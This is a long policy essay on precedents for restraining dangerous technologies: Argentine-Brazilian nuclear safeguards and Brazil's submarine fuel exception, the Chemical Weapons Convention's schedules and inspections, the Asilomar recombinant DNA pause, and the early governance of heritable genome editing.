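Companies that traded abroad had good reason to welcome the deal. The United States had put Brazil on a list of countries it suspected of seeking nuclear weapons, and it blocked the delivery of fast computers to the state oil company Petrobras, the space research institute and universities. Finance ministries and some businesses in both countries thought that the nuclear programmes were putting off foreign investors. Inflation was out of control, and Collor and Menem had both won office by promising to stop it. Secrecy was costing these countries money, so they had a financial reason to open their programmes. A company with a valuable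 manufacturing method has the opposite incentive, because its profits often depend on keeping the method secret.

### Enrichment, reactors and the NPT

Both countries still enrich uranium. In 2024 ABACC safeguarded five enrichment facilities, three in Brazil and two in Argentina, and Dunlap counts them among only six countries without nuclear weapons that can enrich uranium. In December 2025 the Brazilian navy's technology centre helped ABACC train inspectors for Brazil's plants. Argentina also kept exporting reactors. Its state-owned company INVAP, which had built Pilcaniyeu, supplied the research reactor that Australia opened near Sydney in 2007.

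Argentina and Brazil also stayed outside the NPT for several years because they thought it unfair that five powers could keep their weapons. The Treaty of Tlatelolco took effect for both in 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Neither had to close an enrichment plant to join, so both still have the latent capability, now under inspection.

### The submarine exception

Nuclear propulsion is the hardest of these activities to inspect. A submarine carries enriched uranium out to sea for long periods, and navies guard their reactor designs. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement allows a country to withdraw material from safeguards for a military purpose other than explosives, such as powering a submarine. According to InDepthNews, critics object that inspectors then lose track of the material and that other countries may follow the example. A government could claim that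 its uranium was at sea while using it to make a bomb.

Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement is stricter. Safeguards on the fuel do not lapse, and special procedures replace the usual ones only while the fuel is in use for propulsion. The 1991 negotiators left these procedures for later, so Brazil now has to work them out with ABACC and the IAEA. Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to start, according to the IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2024), and submitted a first proposal in May 2022, according to its own 2022 working paper. In November 2025 Chitaru Shimizu told the IAEA Board of Governors that Japan welcomed faster progress and regular checks of design information. The Australian mission in Vienna said in *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion* that Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines itself, wants the IAEA to send any finished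 arrangement to the board.

The talks were still going on in May 2026, when Brazil told the NPT review conference that its submarine posed no proliferation risk because it would carry conventional weapons and run on low-enriched uranium. This fuel does reduce the risk, because it is enriched to less than 20 percent and needs further enrichment before anyone can make a bomb from it. But Brazil has enrichment plants, so its claim depends on how well inspectors can track both the fuel and the plants. Representatives of all four parties to the agreement met again in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November.

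The submarine is very late; in 2009 Brazil planned to have it in service by 2021. The navy's nuclear programme became the country's largest military investment in 2025, according to *Programa nuclear de la Marina pasa a liderar las inversiones militares* (Carmini, 2026). In August 2026 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva watched workers at Aramar assembling the reactor and promised more money, according to *Lula promete recursos para submarino nuclear e alerta para fuga de cérebros* (Correia, 2026). A month later the expected date was 2038, and the navy said it needed another $194 million a year, according to *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026). The delay gives the negotiators more than a decade before any fuel goes to sea, but they may need the special procedures sooner because Article 13 also covers prototype reactors on land.

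## The chemical weapons ban and the chemical industry

A ban on chemical weapons has to cover thousands of private plants, far more than nuclear inspectors have to visit in Argentina and Brazil, because companies make and sell many of the ingredients of poison gas, and even some of the gases, for ordinary purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997, required every member to destroy its chemical weapons, including those that Nixon had kept in the United States arsenal.

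Joy cited the convention in 2000, and it suits his purpose better than his other precedents because it governs what firms do for profit. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, from the Arms Control Association, describes the convention's monitoring of private dual-use plants as new for an arms treaty.

### A ban on a purpose

The negotiators could not ban all poisonous chemicals because industry uses some of them. Phosgene killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, but manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The treaty therefore bans toxic chemicals depending on why someone holds them, a rule known as the general purpose criterion.

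Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), counts every toxic chemical and precursor (ingredient) as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. The types and quantities must also fit the permitted purpose. India's national authority (NACWC) explains in *Fundamental Provisions* that this limit on types and quantities guards against abuse of the exception for permitted purposes. A company with 50 tonnes of a nerve-gas ingredient, and no product that needs it, cannot escape the ban by claiming a permitted purpose.

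A closed list would have been easier to apply, but it would have missed anything new. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. Epibatidine is on none of the treaty's lists. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias, who then led the organisation, explained that the treaty covers any use of a toxic chemical to kill people through its toxicity, whether the poison comes from an animal or a laboratory. Under the convention, it makes no difference whether a toxin counts as chemical or biological, the question that had divided Nixon's officials.

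### Following one chemical through the rules

Inspectors cannot visit every site that holds something toxic, so the treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. It also covers plants that make none of the listed chemicals but could perhaps switch to making them. The schedules determine who must report and who may expect inspectors, but the ban also applies to chemicals that are not listed.

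| Class | What it covers | Yearly amount from which a site must declare | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve and blister agents, and other chemicals with very few peaceful uses | 100 grams for most laboratories | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Mostly precursors with some commercial use, such as thiodiglycol | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry often makes in bulk, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 10 |
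| Other production plants | Plants making unlisted organic (carbon-based) chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 130 |

Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes, and also a precursor of mustard gas. Under the Schedule 2 rules, a company must declare its thiodiglycol if it produces, processes or consumes more than one tonne in a year. A British ink maker that uses 12 tonnes a year therefore has to declare its use, even if it bought all of the chemical from a supplier.

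The company reports to a national authority, which in Britain is part of the energy ministry. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the authority must send the OPCW figures for the past year within 90 days of the year's end, and a forecast for the next year at least 60 days before it begins. A factory that used only 800 kilograms would still have to report the amount to the British government, which adds such amounts into a national total.

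Because the ink maker uses more than 10 tonnes, the OPCW may also inspect it. The inspectors give 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to four days. They compare the declaration with the plant's records and equipment, check that nobody has diverted the chemical, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. The rules for phosgene are lighter because so much of it is in legitimate use. Only its producers have to declare it, and routine inspections start above 200 tonnes.

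The treaty also limits the company's choice of customers. Since 2000, it has barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so the ink maker could not sell its surplus to a firm in Egypt. If an employee took ten kilograms home to make mustard gas, that amount would be a chemical weapon, even though it is far below every threshold.

### How much the inspectors see

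The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, though Arias warned that travel costs and worsening security might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan. Inspectors spend the most time at plants with the most sensitive chemicals. In 2024, a visit to a Schedule 2 plant took about 18 inspector-days on average, compared with about eight for other production plants (calculated from OPCW (2025)).

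These visits reach a small part of the industry. CBW Magazine (2013) reported 5,382 declared industrial sites in 80 countries. If the number is still similar, the OPCW would need 27 years at its present pace to visit each site once. In Britain, 66 organisations declared plants in the unlisted class in 2025, and inspectors visited three of those plants. Inspections this infrequent may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but they are much less likely to catch a careful cheat, and nobody can know how many diversions the inspectors have missed.

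The system also depends on national laws, because a treaty binds governments, which must then bind their companies. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reports that 62 of 193 members had no such law or only part of one. Countries also often submit their declarations late. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 90 countries with relevant activity in 2024, 21 of which missed the deadline.

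Despite these gaps, governments can police a commercial field for a forbidden purpose without shutting the field down. Nearly thirty years after the treaty took effect, chemical companies still make phosgene for plastics and thiodiglycol for ink. Because the convention did not ban chemistry as a field, it also avoided the loss of treatments that Kurzweil had feared. The number of British organisations declaring unlisted plants has halved since 1997, but the long decline of British manufacturing explains this better than the prospect of an inspection about every twenty years.

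### Why the companies agreed

American chemical companies came to support a ban, but in the 1960s they had lobbied against the Geneva Protocol and for more spending on chemical warfare. Winzoski (2011), in *Opting Out of the Iron Triangle*, attributes their change of mind largely to a damaged reputation. Seven of them had made Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, and Vietnam veterans sued them. In 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Helping to abolish poison gas was a way for the industry to repair its image.

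In 1990 the chemical companies showed how much their position had changed. The US Army was producing binary weapons, shells in which two less dangerous chemicals mix in flight to form nerve gas, and needed an ingredient that two American companies could supply. According to HuffPost UK's *What Happened to the US Army's Chemical Weapons?*, both refused the contract. One was Occidental Chemical, whose corporate group was already in court over toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State. Five weeks later the administration of George H. W. Bush offered to stop making binary weapons, and in June it concluded a chemical disarmament agreement with the Soviet Union.

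Winzoski thinks the refusal left Bush no other option. That seems too strong, since his government never tried to buy the ingredient abroad and gave up its attempt to force Occidental to sell. The companies probably made it easier for Bush to make a choice he was already inclined to make.

Chemical companies had financial reasons to support the treaty, as well as concern for their reputation. The treaty limits trade with countries outside it, which would have hurt American exporters if the Senate had rejected it. *Industry strongly supports CWC*, a 1990s briefing kept online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), cites the Chemical Manufacturers Association's estimate that $600 million a year was at risk. Companies also wanted their foreign competitors to face the same controls. The International Council of Chemical Associations, whose members account for about 80 percent of world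 production, argued in a paper for the OPCW that controls should be universal to avoid distorting competition (ICCA). Shared controls answer Kurzweil's objection that stopping alone is economic suicide, at least where nearly every country joins.

The industry worried most about trade secrets, so it helped to write the rules. Fred Webber, the association's president, told the Senate that his members had helped to draft the inspection and record-keeping procedures and had tested them repeatedly in working plants (FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*). Under the final text, a company can cover equipment or keep inspectors out of an area that has no bearing on the declaration, and the OPCW must protect what its staff learn. The chemical industry thus accepted a limited version of the bargain over company secrets that Joy later proposed.

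The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) warned that as many as 8,000 American companies might face new paperwork, that inspections without warrants would violate constitutional rights, and that government trial inspections had already shown how secrets could leak. It added that most of the affected companies did not know about the coming requirements, which was probably fair, because a trade association speaks mainly for large firms with lawyers. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, but on condition that no sample from an American plant leave the country for analysis. This protects secrets but weakens verification somewhat, since other governments have to trust results from American laboratories.

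The burden has been lighter in Britain than the critics feared for the United States. About 350 organisations deal with the British authority each year, most only to report small amounts for the national total. Nine had enough Schedule 2 activity in 2025 to file a full declaration, and none had enough for Schedule 3. All inspections that year ended without unresolved issues, according to a ministry that has an interest in the system running smoothly.

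The most important reason companies accepted the treaty may have been that it put little of their business at stake. No company had a civilian market for nerve gas, and the treaty's preamble, in the text from the Conference on Disarmament, states a wish to promote free trade in chemicals. Companies agreed to some paperwork and occasional inspections, and could keep selling nearly all their products. They have resisted broader obligations. On its website, ICCA objects that some of the OPCW's work on chemical safety goes beyond the treaty and implies that the industry is fundamentally unsafe. A company whose main product was the danger would have had much more to lose, and a better image and access to foreign markets might not have persuaded it.

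### Destroyed stockpiles, Syria and assassinations

Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and by July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all of it. The United States finished last. Members also declared 97 former weapons factories, then destroyed 74 and converted 23 to permitted uses. Jakob's *Chemical weapon control and disarmament* lists Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan as the only four UN members still outside the convention.

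But inspectors could verify only what governments had declared. Syria joined in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up the stockpile it declared. The OPCW soon found the declaration incomplete, and Syrian forces went on using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. In 2021 the other members suspended some of Syria's rights, but this did little to change the government's behaviour.

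Inspectors could search more freely only after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. More than 100 places may have been part of his chemical weapons programme. In January 2026 a team went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and learned that somebody had taken them to a scrapyard a month earlier. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The work may slow because the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, as Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

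Better industry inspections would not have prevented most of this. Syrian forces often used chlorine, which is not on any of the schedules because water companies and factories everywhere need it. The general purpose criterion made the attacks illegal but could not stop the air force from getting the chemical.

Under the treaty, a member that suspects another government of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site in that country's territory at short notice. No government had requested one by the end of 2024. Members may fear that the target would retaliate by demanding one too, or that inspectors would arrive too late and seem to clear a guilty country.

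Assassins need so little poison that thresholds in tonnes are irrelevant to them. In 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died within hours. In 2018 somebody put a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents from a secret Soviet programme, on a door handle in Salisbury, England. The former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter survived, but the discarded poison killed a woman whose partner had found it. Britain blamed Russia, which had finished destroying its declared stockpile the year before. Members added the Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019, although the general purpose criterion already covered them.

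### Chemical design with AI

A new poison is illegal as soon as somebody makes it as a weapon, but the declarations and inspections cover known chemicals and sizeable plants. The OPCW's scientific advisers found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the AI tools chemists use to predict a molecule's properties and plan how to make it could also reduce the time and expertise needed to design a toxic one. They were also concerned about automated laboratories that customers operate remotely. If machines replace some of chemists' practical skill, inspectors may lose some of the usual signs of a weapons programme, such as a group of specialists working together.

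The advisers recommended watching AI in chemistry closely, working with the companies and laboratories that develop it, and sharing warning signs of misuse with member governments. They did not propose restricting it. They also wanted the OPCW to use AI, for instance to turn decades of declarations into searchable data and pick out inconsistencies for a human expert to check. That might help a small inspectorate choose its 200 or so visits better. The organisation's draft budget for 2026–27 included one new post for AI and data science, which would also cover knowledge management.

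## The pause on recombinant DNA research, 1974–1976

Chemical companies accepted inspectors without giving up any chemistry they valued. In July 1974 a group of molecular biologists went further and stopped some of their own research, in a civilian field, because they did not know what it might release. Their moratorium, a pause on specified work that can later be lifted, lasted seven months.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the usual method. Researchers take a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that a bacterium carries besides its chromosome, and cut it open with an enzyme. They cut up DNA from another species, such as a frog, in the same way and mix the two. Some of the loops close around a piece of frog DNA, and the researchers put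 these back into bacteria. Whenever such a bacterium divides, both daughter cells receive a copy. The result is still a bacterium, because the foreign piece usually amounts to less than a thousandth of its DNA. Growing these bacteria gives biologists as many copies of a gene as they want. If the bacteria can use the gene, they also make the protein it codes for, which is how drug companies now produce insulin.

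Researchers were worried because the usual host was *Escherichia coli*. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. If a researcher put a gene from a tumour virus into *E. coli* and the bacteria escaped, the gene might spread through a population that nobody could treat or even identify. The biologist Sydney Brenner warned that accidents in this field would be "self-replicating and could also be contagious" (Cobb, 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*). Joy had the same fear about all three of his technologies 25 years later.

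### The Berg letter

In June 1973 biologists at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of small research meetings, voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The academy appointed a committee under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. In July 1974 its eleven members published their answer as a letter in *Science*. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment:

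- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

For experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, they advised only caution. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, to set up a committee to write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were judging potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that some worthwhile experiments might never be done.

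Many scientists protested. Even so, everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

### Asilomar replaces the pause with containment

About 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and some journalists. The scientists were reluctant to give anything up. Alex Capron, who attended, recalled in NPR's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that scientists queued at the payphone during breaks to tell colleagues about the advances they had just heard of. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's double helix, had signed Berg's letter but now thought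 everybody should get on with the work, and heckled that nobody could even measure the risks.

The lawyers warned that if the scientists did not take the lead, outsiders who knew less and cared less about the field would step in. Cobb thinks this fear persuaded those at the meeting to accept rules.

The organisers set out those rules in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), which the academy approved in May. They concluded that most of the work should go ahead, behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. They sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk. A minimal-risk laboratory needed little more than lab coats and a ban on eating and smoking, while a high-risk one needed air locks, showers and filtered exhaust. They still wanted scientists to defer a few experiments, including cloning toxin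 genes and DNA from highly dangerous germs.

Biological containment was the meeting's most useful idea. Researchers could supplement walls and filters by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Nobody has an equivalent safeguard for bombs, but in nanotechnology, Ralph Merkle's design for replicators that depend on a central server uses the same principle.

### What the NIH guidelines forbade and allowed

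The NIH's new committee first met the day after Asilomar, and the agency issued its guidelines in June 1976. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists six things that researchers were not to do for the time being:

- use DNA from the more dangerous disease agents, such as Lassa virus, or from certain tumour viruses;
- clone genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom;
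- make a plant disease more virulent or able to attack more species;
- release any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment;
- give microbes a drug resistance that they do not acquire naturally, if this could undermine a treatment;
- grow more than 10 litres of a culture whose recombinant DNA was known to make a harmful product, unless the committee made an exception.

The NIH thought that its best laboratories could probably contain such organisms, but that the damage would be too great if they failed.

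All other experiments needed both physical and biological containment. The lowest physical level, P1, was the ordinary practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory. At P2 scientists used safety cabinets for some steps, at P3 air flowed only into the laboratory, and at P4 scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The biological levels applied to *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that seldom settles in the human gut. EK1 meant the standard strain with approved plasmids or viruses to carry the new genes. EK2 meant a version that researchers had weakened further, for example by making it need nutrients scarce in nature, and EK3 meant an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals or people.

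The table gives the requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers cut up all of an organism's DNA and put the unsorted pieces into *E. coli*.

| Source of the DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Humans and other primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates, such as frogs | P2 with EK2 |
| Harmless plants | P2 with EK1 |
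| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

A biologist looking for a bird gene therefore needed a P3 laboratory and a weakened host. If she first purified the gene to 99 percent and showed it was harmless, she could drop one step on either scale. Primate DNA was the most restricted because it might contain hidden viruses that could infect people. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so shotgun work on primate DNA required one of the few P4 laboratories.

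The NIH deliberately set the levels high and planned to lower them as evidence came in. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 the NIH lowered the requirements for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982) traces the later steps. About 80 percent of studies used K-12, and in July 1981 the NIH exempted K-12 research from the guidelines. David Baltimore, who had signed the letter and helped to organise Asilomar, wanted to make the rules voluntary, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

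By 1983, Talbot writes, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones, and no one had demonstrated a hazard. The biologists had been wrong about the danger, at least for the strain that most of them used. They had also built a system that let them discover their error and respond to it, which is harder under a permanent ban.

### Why the pause held

Very few people could have broken the pause. According to *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025), only a handful of laboratories in the world could do recombinant DNA research in 1975. Two of the scientists who had signed the letter, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had developed the basic technique. So the pause largely restrained the people who had asked for it. A scientist who ignored it would have had to publish the results to get credit for them, and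 the whole field would have known.

American molecular biologists also depended heavily on NIH funding. During the pause the agency had no rules on recombinant DNA to enforce, but Berg's committee had publicly asked it to write some, and a scientist who defied the letter must have wondered whether this would hurt their next grant application. After June 1976 the risk to funding was explicit, because applicants had to estimate the hazard of their experiments and certify that they had the right facilities.

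Scientists also gave up little by pausing. The pause covered two types of experiment and left many others open, and the letter had included a promise of a meeting within months. Because everyone stopped together, nobody fell behind a rival. Kurzweil's warning about economic suicide hardly applied, as there was no product to lose. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that the techniques had no practical application yet, though they expected important ones and warned that large-scale use in industry, medicine and farming might cause serious problems.

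### A patent, a company and a court ruling

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) records that Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause, with Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. Berg found out a few weeks before Asilomar and, according to Cobb, was horrified. The people at the meeting did not know. Cobb thinks that if they had, the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich.

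In 1976, the year the NIH issued its guidelines, Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech to make drugs with recombinant bacteria. The NIH could withhold grants from a university, but Genentech was spending private money, so the guidelines did not bind it. Members of Congress tried to close this gap in 1977. They introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA and heard more than 100 witnesses, but no bill reached the floor of either chamber. A 1980 bill that would only have required companies to tell the government what they were doing also failed.

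Most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. By 1983, 51 of them had registered their safety committees with the NIH, and several had received its permission to grow more than 10 litres of bacteria that made human insulin, growth hormone and other proteins. This is a decent record, but following the guidelines demanded little. By the time companies had much to sell, the NIH had relaxed most of its rules, so no firm had to choose between the guidelines and a valuable product.

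In June 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* that an inventor could patent a living organism made in the laboratory. The case concerned a bacterium that Ananda Chakrabarty, a microbiologist at General Electric, had altered to break down oil. After the ruling, a company that paused its research would lose time, and a competitor might patent the organism first.

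### Cambridge writes its own rules

The strictest control on private firms came from the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in 1976. Several of Harvard's own biologists objected, a local paper ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard", and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university, called hearings. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that Vellucci changed the question from how scientists should manage risk inside a laboratory, which had been the issue at Asilomar, to what would come out of the laboratory's drains in one of the most densely populated cities in the country.

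The council imposed a moratorium (three months according to Scheffler, six according to Talbot) and appointed a review board of residents. The members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and Talbot writes that none had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with some extra safeguards. The city made these recommendations law in February 1977 and banned P4 work. Unlike the NIH, the city could enforce the rules on anyone within its limits, whoever funded the work.

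At first companies tried to avoid places where they expected local restrictions. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly because it expected trouble in Berkeley. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and a founder of Biogen, feared that the Cambridge rules would delay him, so he used his Biogen connections to do crucial cloning experiments at Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare laboratory. Companies can escape a local ban by moving, which is harder for universities.

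Yet Biogen settled in Cambridge, because it wanted to be near Harvard and MIT and its managers noticed that neighbouring towns without rules were less predictable. When another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried to settle in Somerville, next door, 200 worried residents came to a meeting, the city seemed ready to prohibit the research, and the firm gave up the site. Biogen's staff told one another that the battle had already been fought in Cambridge. Biogen also found that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and helped to negotiate a new one, which passed in 1981. The company accepted inspections and fees but refused to let the city reconsider its permit every year. By 2024, the Boston area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world, and 90 communities there had their own rules.

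Scheffler concludes that local regulation helped the industry more than it hindered it. Chemical companies reached a similar conclusion about the Chemical Weapons Convention. In both cases, though, the rules governed how firms worked and let them keep their products. Vellucci himself changed his mind once jobs and taxes were at stake. In 1982 he privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company in Cambridge.

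### How people have judged Asilomar

Admirers of Asilomar say it showed that scientists can govern themselves. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the outcome a remarkable success. In their account, biologists paused the research, worked out precautions and loosened them when the fears proved greatly overstated, and the field went on to produce insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops. Much of this is fair, but they measure success by how well the research flourished afterwards. By that standard, Asilomar is evidence that scientists can manage a field, but not that they can give one up.

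The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), criticised the meeting for dealing with "the means, not the ends" and excluding human genetic intervention and possible abuses. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that this kind of self-regulation gives scientists autonomy for a while but creates distrust in the long run. The organisers did want to keep control. Berg later wrote, in a passage quoted in *Trust in Science*, that researchers had feared "crippling restrictions" if the public debated the matter. Somerville's experience gives that fear some support, but in Cambridge the citizens' board listened to both sides and ended up close to the NIH's position, which suggests that Berg worried too much.

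The omission of weapons from the Asilomar meeting looks worse in hindsight. The organisers considered deliberate misuse outside the meeting's scope, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which followed the American renunciation of 1969, seemed to have dealt with it. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved. A debate there would probably not have stopped the programme. In June 1982 the NIH's committee considered forbidding the use of recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. It declined because it thought the convention's wording already covered such work, which was true but left the problem of enforcement unsolved.

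For the fiftieth anniversary, in February 2025, about 300 people from 25 countries returned to Asilomar, including social scientists, artists, Indigenous representatives and many young researchers. They published 27 "entreaties", one of them on mirror life, each of which needed the support of only a tenth of the participants. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) points out that the scientists in 1975 promised to restrain themselves, and the NIH could turn that promise into rules, whereas the participants in 2025 asked others to act and bound themselves to nothing. But a promise from this broader group would have been worth less than the earlier one. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told NPR that a tiny number of people did this work in 1975 and could more or less keep it under control. The tools are now cheap and widely available, and he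 finds it hard to imagine such a meeting happening again.

Berg had reached a similar view by 2008. According to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*, he thought a conference seeking consensus on the more contentious issues of that time would end in acrimony. Cobb advises holding the argument before a technology becomes commercial. In 1974 that left very little time, since Stanford applied for its patent just over three months after Berg's letter appeared.

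## Heritable genome editing and mirror bacteria

Cobb advises debating a technology before it becomes commercial. That advice comes late for heritable genome editing, which means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child is born with the change and can pass it on. Several companies have set out to sell it. The advice suits mirror bacteria better, because nobody has made one or has a product that depends on one. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical cells built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Scientists have called for a halt to heritable editing and to the creation of mirror bacteria, but most of them want related research to continue.

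### How embryo editing would work

Doctors already edit patients' genes. In December 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Casgevy, a sickle cell treatment made with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Such treatments alter only somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction, so a patient's children do not inherit the change. Gene therapies often cost millions of dollars per patient, and the editing tool has to reach the right organ. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains the appeal of editing an embryo when it is a single cell, since one injection could in theory change every cell of the future body.

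A clinic would begin with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), collecting perhaps 10 to 20 eggs and injecting CRISPR into them along with the sperm. CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA at a target site on one of the chromosomes. Scientists also supply a correct piece of DNA, in the hope that the cell will copy it when repairing the cut. Sometimes the cell inserts or deletes DNA instead, and occasionally it loses a whole chromosome. Two newer methods, base editing and prime editing, rewrite short stretches of DNA without breaking both strands. In a study of prime editing in somatic cells, fewer than one edit in 500 led to an unintended insertion or deletion.

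Even a precise editing tool may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, which biologists call mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing before it transfers the embryo to the womb, so a good result does not rule out errors in the remaining cells. In 2020 the American national academies and Britain's Royal Society found it hard to imagine a test that could rule out such errors.

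Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease do not need editing, because a clinic can test their embryos and transfer a healthy one. If each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene, and the disease requires two, each embryo has a one in four chance of being affected. Editing offers something new only when every embryo would have the disease, for example because both parents have two faulty copies. Researchers estimated in 2019 that, across 19 single-gene disorders, fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States fit this description. The academies thought there might be up to 200 such couples with beta thalassaemia, a blood disorder, in India, and perhaps thousands with sickle cell disease in sub-Saharan Africa.

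A company that served only these couples would have a small market, at least in rich countries. Some entrepreneurs openly want a larger one. At a conference in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, who cofounded the company Nucleostream, argued that editing embryos makes sense only for enhancement, and that nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the organisers, hopes that a more intelligent generation would be more likely to avoid the dangers of AI. Experts doubt that editing could raise intelligence much, because it depends on large numbers of genes and on upbringing. But parents might still pay for it, and others might then feel pressure to do the same.

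### He Jiankui and the national bans

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twins had been born from embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV, and the edits, to a gene called CCR5, were meant to make the children resistant to the virus. A third child followed, according to *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy*.

Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited what he did. But according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025), the guidelines specified no charge or sentence, and the ethics committee at his institution had not followed the rules. Prosecutors had to use a law against practising medicine without a licence. In December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison and also jailed two associates. A year later China made it a crime to implant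 an edited embryo.

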